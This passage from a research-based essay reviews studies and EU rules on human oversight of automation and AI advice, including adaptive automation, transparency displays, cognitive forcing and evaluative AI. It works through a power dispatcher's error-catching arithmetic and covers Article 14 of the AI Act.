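Operators may also dislike software that takes work away or gives it back without asking. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 US Army aviators, who watched warning lights, answered radio calls, tracked a target and balanced fuel tanks. Software estimated their workload from the tasks under way, with separate thresholds for overload and underload. In some sessions it suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided whether to accept it. In others it made the change itself, and the aviator couldn't reverse it.

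The researchers froze the simulation at intervals to test what the aviators knew:

| Average score, out of 1 | Aviator decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| Perceiving its current state | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.62 to 0.66 |

Aviators who made the decisions understood much more. They also spent less time checking the automated tasks, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as greater trust. Overall workload did not clearly differ.

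The gain in understanding may be partly due to the questions, since one asked which tasks had been automated, and that is easier to remember for someone who pressed the switches. Perception scores were also lower, possibly because making the decisions took some attention away from the instruments. The experiment supports asking the operator first, but less strongly than the understanding scores alone would.

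Asking first won't work if the operator is too overloaded to answer. In a driving experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, a system that took over the steering was best at avoiding collisions, but drivers liked it less than systems that only warned them or stiffened the wheel. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan suggest that people will more readily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. The dispatcher's software might therefore offer to sort her alarms and do so if she hasn't answered within 20 seconds. Software that locked a switch she had decided to open would be harder to justify.

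### Estimating load from a vessel's own data

A designer could estimate load from the situation instead of from sensors on the operator's body. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for a submarine technician who handles weapons and tracks other vessels while watching for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. AI investigates each security alert and writes its reasoning for the technician to review, but produces more than anyone could read.

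The proposed system would estimate load from data the submarine already records, using rules such as these:

| What the submarine records | Estimated load |
|---|---|
| A torpedo in the water or a person overboard | High |
| Travelling on the surface or at periscope depth | High |
| More than 15 other vessels or objects being tracked | High |
| Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour | High |
| On the surface for communications, or in dock | Medium |
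| Deep under water | Low |

When load is high, the AI would handle the less important alerts and show the technician only the riskiest. When load is low, the technician would review more of the AI's work, which should also help preserve skill. The system would log everything it handled alone and would regularly make the technician review some alerts, whatever the load, to discourage automatic approval.

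A real attack could come while the technician is busy, so Conklin and colleagues estimate the risk of attack separately from load, mainly from whether the submarine is communicating with the outside world. The system would show more alerts during a routine exchange of messages, when load is low and the risk is higher, and fewer while the crew is evading a torpedo with all communications off.

Unlike EEG, this method needs no electrodes and no fitting at the start of a watch. It also avoids one objection to monitoring people's bodies, which is that they may fear their employer will use the data to judge them. Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, raise this concern about air traffic control, where such monitoring was still being tested.

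But the submarine's data measure task load, and mental workload also depends on the person. A rested expert and an exhausted beginner doing the same tasks would get the same score. Under the rules, a dull watch could also count as spare capacity, even though a technician at the end of a long night may be barely awake.

Conklin and colleagues' central hypothesis is that such data can predict how well people review alerts. They haven't tested it, and they say the thresholds still need calibrating. One test would be to plant the same faulty AI reports in busy and quiet periods of a simulated watch, then see whether the load score predicts which ones technicians miss. If it did, a power company could try a similar score based on the number of failed lines, active alarms and incoming calls.

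### Breaks, rotation and refresher training

Rest is the simplest remedy for fading attention, and it doesn't depend on a sensor. A half-hour break fully restored performance in Mackworth's clock test. Switching tasks might have a similar effect, but his result doesn't establish that because his participants rested.

The main drawback of more frequent breaks is that they require more staff. British rules have long limited air traffic controllers to two hours' work before a break of at least 30 minutes. With 30-minute breaks, each person covers a desk for 80 per cent of the time, so four desks need five people. But attention in monitoring experiments usually declined within 35 minutes. Alternating half an hour of work with half an hour of rest would fit those results better, but would need eight people for the same four desks.

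Frequent changes also mean that more people take over without knowing what has been happening. To avoid this, the plant operators Bainbridge described came in before their shifts began. A dispatcher who worked for only half an hour at a time might leave just as she had come to understand the state of the network. Complicated work may therefore call for longer stints with an overlap between colleagues, though shorter ones may suit simple monitoring.

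Even well-rested people lose skills they don't use. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined studies of how skills decline without practice. The loss was 0.1 standard deviations immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year. On a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 would put the average person below about 92 per cent of people whose training was fresh. Mental skills declined more than physical ones, which fits the experience of the airline pilots who could still fly by hand but struggled to navigate without the computer.

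Periodic manual control can help people keep their skills, but mostly the ones they use in routine work. A dispatcher who balances the network by hand on a calm night gets no practice at working out which of two failures came first. She needs refresher training for that, in a simulator with faults she isn't expecting, and probably more than once a year.

It would be risky to assume that adaptive automation makes such training unnecessary. None of the studies Johnson combined measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance soon after people used adaptive automation. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

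## How should AI advice be presented, and what do the rules require?

However people and machines divide the work, someone usually has to judge the machine's advice. Suppose a dispatcher's AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, and 50 of them are wrong. She can make mistakes by following wrong advice or by overriding correct advice. If she overrides 2 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, that causes 19 mistakes. The total then depends on how many of the 50 errors she catches:

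| Errors she catches | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice overridden | Total mistakes | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 19 | 49 | 4.9% |
| 80% | 10 | 19 | 29 | 2.9% |

The AI would have made 50 mistakes on its own. A dispatcher who catches 40 per cent of its errors therefore prevents only one mistake in 1,000 recommendations, while one who catches 80 per cent prevents 21. If she caught fewer than 38 per cent, the AI would make fewer mistakes without her. In general:

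share of mistakes = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those errors the user catches, and o is the share of correct recommendations she overrides.

The formula assumes that she corrects every error she catches and that all mistakes are equally serious. In practice, an unnecessary override might take a few minutes, while one bad recommendation could black out a town. Having her check the advice could then be worthwhile even if it slightly increased the number of mistakes.

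A more accurate AI wouldn't remove the problem. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, she could prevent at most 10 mistakes, but overriding 2 per cent of the correct ones would cause about 20. Designers therefore need to know both how often an adviser is right and how the way it presents advice affects the errors people catch and the good advice they reject.

### Showing what the automation is doing

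Human-factors researchers call automation "transparent" if its display shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Engineers in some other fields use the word in almost the opposite sense, for technology that works so smoothly that people don't notice it.

Boeing took the second approach with MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites emails showing that MCAS's developers meant it to work unnoticed. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

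Showing operators more of what automation is doing doesn't necessarily help, though hidden automation can be dangerous. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The first two made the automation of individual components more visible, including the controllers that adjust equipment and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, software carried out whole procedures, and extra displays showed the crews what it was doing.

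Transparency helped with the components but not with the procedure software. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, gives more detail. In the component experiments, the displays showed automatic activity beside the equipment concerned, and crews found the work less demanding and responded faster to disturbances.

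Awareness improved only in the second experiment, when spoken messages told crews what had failed and why. The messages in the first experiment identified only what had failed. But operators rated their own awareness, so the explanations may have made them more confident without making them more aware.

In the third experiment, the software started the plant from cold. Its displays listed past and current actions, the stage of the procedure and any alerts. Crews did not report a lower workload or show better awareness. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its readings less often.

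The extra displays may have drawn the crews' eyes away from the plant. A detailed list of completed steps may also have reassured them that all was well. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either would be a concern for designers of AI agents, whose progress reports are much more like the displays in the third experiment than those in the first two.

Across 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance. Workload was higher in only two. But 12 of the experiments tested people with no expertise in the job, mostly students or members of the public, so the nuclear results deserve more weight than one study in 17 normally would.

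### A disputed result from Army aviators

The Army experiment in which aviators or software switched automation on and off also tested transparency. In half of the sessions, Vogl and colleagues gave the 24 aviators an extra panel that showed the software's estimate of their workload and the thresholds at which the software would recommend or make a change. The panel also let them adjust some of the software's decisions. In the other sessions, they had only the automation switches.

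Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload, and recommend hiding it by default during demanding flights. They base this on a statistical combination of ten measures, including ratings, pupil size and performance. The averages in their results tell a less clear story:

| Average across both ways of switching | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Workload on the NASA-TLX, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
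| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Monitoring of warning lights, out of 100 | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding the situation, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Predicting what comes next, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed with or without the panel. When the researchers tested the ten measures separately, only multitasking efficiency and monitoring differed reliably. The researchers write that both were worse with the panel, but the published averages, as labelled, are better with it. The scores for predicting what comes next have the same contradiction.

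A reversed sign or a wrong label could explain this discrepancy, but the direction of the main finding is still in doubt. The study is therefore weak evidence that transparency raises workload. However, both the text and the averages show that the aviators understood the situation less well with the panel, perhaps because they spent time reading about the automation instead of watching their tasks.

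### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An adviser can also explain its recommendations. In the dispatcher's 1,000 cases, explanations could help her accept more of the correct advice, reject more of the wrong advice, or both.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, tested how transparency affects people's use of automated advice. People accepted 94 per cent of correct advice when the system was highly transparent, compared with 88 per cent when it was moderately transparent. On 950 correct recommendations, an improvement of that size would prevent 57 unnecessary overrides. However, people were no better at rejecting wrong advice when the system was more transparent.

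Trust can also rise without any improvement in judgement. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an automated aid was right 87 per cent of the time, and people followed it in 71 per cent of the cases it got wrong. An explanation raised their trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but did not change how often they followed wrong advice. If the dispatcher caught only 29 per cent of errors, she would fall short of the 38 per cent she needs to improve on her adviser.

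The type of information matters too. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people used an automated aid to avoid collisions at sea in a simulation. When told beforehand which features of the situation the aid relied on, they followed it more and performed better. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation did not help. A briefing before the shift also means that nobody has to read the information in an emergency.

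Vogl and colleagues suggest letting users choose how much to see, which might avoid clutter. But in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people given this choice used automation no more accurately than people with a fixed setting.

Five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in all, found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). Suppose the dispatcher's adviser recommends opening a switch because a line is carrying 310 megawatts and its limit is 300. She can check both figures at a glance. But if the only reason given is that the pattern resembles earlier faults, she would have to repeat the diagnosis to know whether the advice is right, and she will be tempted to accept it unchecked.

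### Making people judge first

If people accept advice too readily, a designer can interrupt the quick decision and require some thought, which researchers call "cognitive forcing." The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos carried out the best-known test with AI advice in 2021. Designs such as making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, or making them wait for it, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, note that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

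Irritation isn't the only drawback. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who had to judge first, or wait, accepted less advice, whether it was right or wrong. This could cancel the benefit. If judging first raised the dispatcher's catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent, she would follow 20 wrong recommendations instead of 30. But if she also overrode 4 per cent of the correct recommendations instead of 2, she would reject 38 of them instead of 19, and her total mistakes would rise from 49 to 58.

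Cognitive forcing doesn't always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought, so an employer can't assume that the people who most need prompting will respond to it.

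Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that people record their own view before seeing the AI's, partly to protect their skills, but there is little evidence for that benefit. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing healthier food in which people learned more when the AI gave them an explanation without a recommendation. They learned nothing extra when they decided first and then saw its recommendation, perhaps because they treated the AI's answer as correct and stopped thinking. Still, learning about nutrition in a short experiment is very different from keeping up a professional skill over several years.

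### Questioning an AI's plan

Judging first is hard when the AI produces a long plan, because users would have to write a whole plan themselves. Ghosh and colleagues tried asking users short questions about the AI's plan instead. They gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to look for assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

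Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, and it didn't increase cognitive load. Asking both that and a "what if" question brought no further gain and may have been worse than asking only one. Yet people thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by surveying its staff would have picked the less effective one.

For a dispatcher, a question about assumptions might be "This plan relies on the repair crew having left line 4. Have they?" She could answer it with one phone call, and a "no" might save someone's life. But Ghosh and colleagues studied office writing, where a bad draft harms nobody and people can take as long as they like, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the question would help during a blackout.

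### Showing evidence without a recommendation

A more radical option is to leave out the recommendation. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, calls this approach "evaluative AI". *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) explains that the system gives evidence for and against several possibilities, and the person decides between them. A dispatcher might see that the order of the alarms suggests a failed transformer, while the voltage readings suggest a damaged line.

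Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this on 290 members of the public. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a particular theme connected some of them. One group had no AI, and another could explore evidence from an AI that made no recommendation. Three more groups received a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

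People who had only the evidence were about as accurate as people who had only a recommendation, but they took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9. Over 30 decisions, that difference would add almost ten minutes.

The difference was in how much evidence people wanted before saying a theme was present, which is the criterion in signal detection theory. All three kinds of recommendation lowered the criterion, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it most. People who saw only the evidence had roughly the same criterion as people without AI. Those who knew more about the subject were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion shifted just as much.

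Benk and Miller think a steady standard matters because an overseer whose standard depends on the AI is a weaker safeguard against its errors. That is reasonable, but a lower standard isn't always harmful. Participants without AI were very cautious, so asking for a little less evidence would have helped them find some themes they missed. The experiment shows that recommendations change how people judge and that a test of accuracy can fail to detect this, but it doesn't show that the slower method leads to better decisions.

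Doctors under time pressure seem to have gained more from recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers to decide, in limited time, whether each of 12 simulated patients, all badly injured children, needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They made more correct decisions when an AI summarised the information and gave a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. With the summary alone, they did not do reliably better than without AI.

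The two AI designs didn't differ reliably from each other either, so the recommendation may not have made the difference. The recommendation's timing may also have helped, because it appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view and could use it as a check. Neither design slowed providers down, but their opinions were sharply divided. Some liked having their decisions checked, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

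### When is extra effort worthwhile?

Under time pressure, it matters more whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision. Mastrianni and colleagues describe one experiment in which people saw the AI's prediction first, and another in which they made their own decision first. With less time, people in the first experiment were less likely to move far enough from a wrong prediction, and people in the second were less likely to change their own minds. A hurried dispatcher may therefore stick with whichever answer came first. Making her own decision first would protect her from a bad recommendation, but could also make her less likely to correct her own mistake.

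In a third experiment, people under time pressure responded faster when they saw the advice before making their own decision, and their accuracy was similar. None of the three experiments tested experts, but they suggest that always requiring people to decide before seeing the advice would be a poor rule for emergencies.

Extra effort is most likely to help when it gives the user new evidence about whether the advice is right. Otherwise it may be only extraneous load, however much it resembles a desirable difficulty. Here is how that might apply to some things that software could ask of a dispatcher:

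| What the software asks her to do | Likely value |
|---|---|
| Name the failed line before she sees its diagnosis | Good if she has time, because she forms an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced |
| Confirm a fact that the plan depends on | Good, because a wrong assumption could make the whole plan unsafe |
| Wait 20 seconds for the advice | Some, but only if she has evidence to examine while she waits |
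| Type a reason for accepting the advice | Little, because she can repeat the AI's own reason |
| Look up a line's limit on another screen | None, because the software could show it beside the advice |

These judgements are inferences from other kinds of work, since none of the experiments tested such requests in a control room. The value of each request would also depend on the situation. Naming the failed line first might be good practice on a quiet night, but it might cause a dangerous delay when the fault is spreading.

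### European aviation rules for AI

EASA, the European aviation regulator, is writing rules for AI, and the questions it asks about people depend on how much the AI does. EASA (2026) distinguishes three levels. The 2024 edition of its concept paper, a document of technical guidance, covered the first two, and the 2026 edition adds the third:

| Level | The AI's role | Main human-factors concern |
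|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | The person decides, so she needs information and explanations that she can understand in time |
| 2, cooperation | Carries out agreed tasks towards the person's goal | She needs feedback on what the AI has decided and done |
| 2, collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal | They need a common picture of the situation and a way to reassign tasks as it changes |
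| 3 | Performs advanced automation | The person may be somewhere else, or there may be nobody present |

The experiments on advice are most relevant to Level 1. The nuclear procedure software is closer to Level 2, and seeing a list of its actions didn't help crews supervise it. At Level 3, the display may matter less than whether anyone can step in.

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that they set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

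The new edition of the concept paper came out in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It is also a draft, so neither document obliges manufacturers in general to measure how well pilots or controllers catch an AI's errors. Guidance can still affect individual products before a regulation takes effect. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

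At a conference in September 2026, EASA featured FOR-DEC AI, a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Ryan quotes the company's assurance that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The design has much in common with evaluative AI, but a pilot can make the final decision and still miss most of the software's mistakes, so measurement would be useful.

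### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024, has a more general rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, those people must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when something is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
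- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26).

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI. Under the Act, that includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so the dispatcher's adviser might qualify if the network's safety depended on it. A tool that only drafted her shift reports presumably wouldn't. Aviation AI is instead covered by EU aviation rules, which have to take the Act's requirements into account. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

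The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as electricity supply, and from August 2027 for AI in products that already needed safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A power company should check the latest version of the Act to see which dates apply.

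Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch or require testing with users. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without knowing whether operators notice bad advice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

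Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They say a person can achieve this by taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, or working with it so well that the pair does better than either alone. The dispatcher who catches 40 per cent of errors barely improves on the AI. Her employer would need to test her without it to find out whether the pair also does better than she would alone.

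Such a test needn't be very large. Suppose an employer plants 20 errors among an adviser's recommendations in a simulator. A dispatcher who catches 40 per cent of errors in the long run would usually find between 4 and 12 of them, and one who catches 80 per cent would usually find between 13 and 19. But if only 5 per cent of recommendations were wrong, as in the opening example, a dispatcher would have to judge 400 to see 20 errors. The employer could save time by making errors more common, but people tend to look harder for errors when they see them often, so the test would probably overstate how many she would catch on an ordinary shift.
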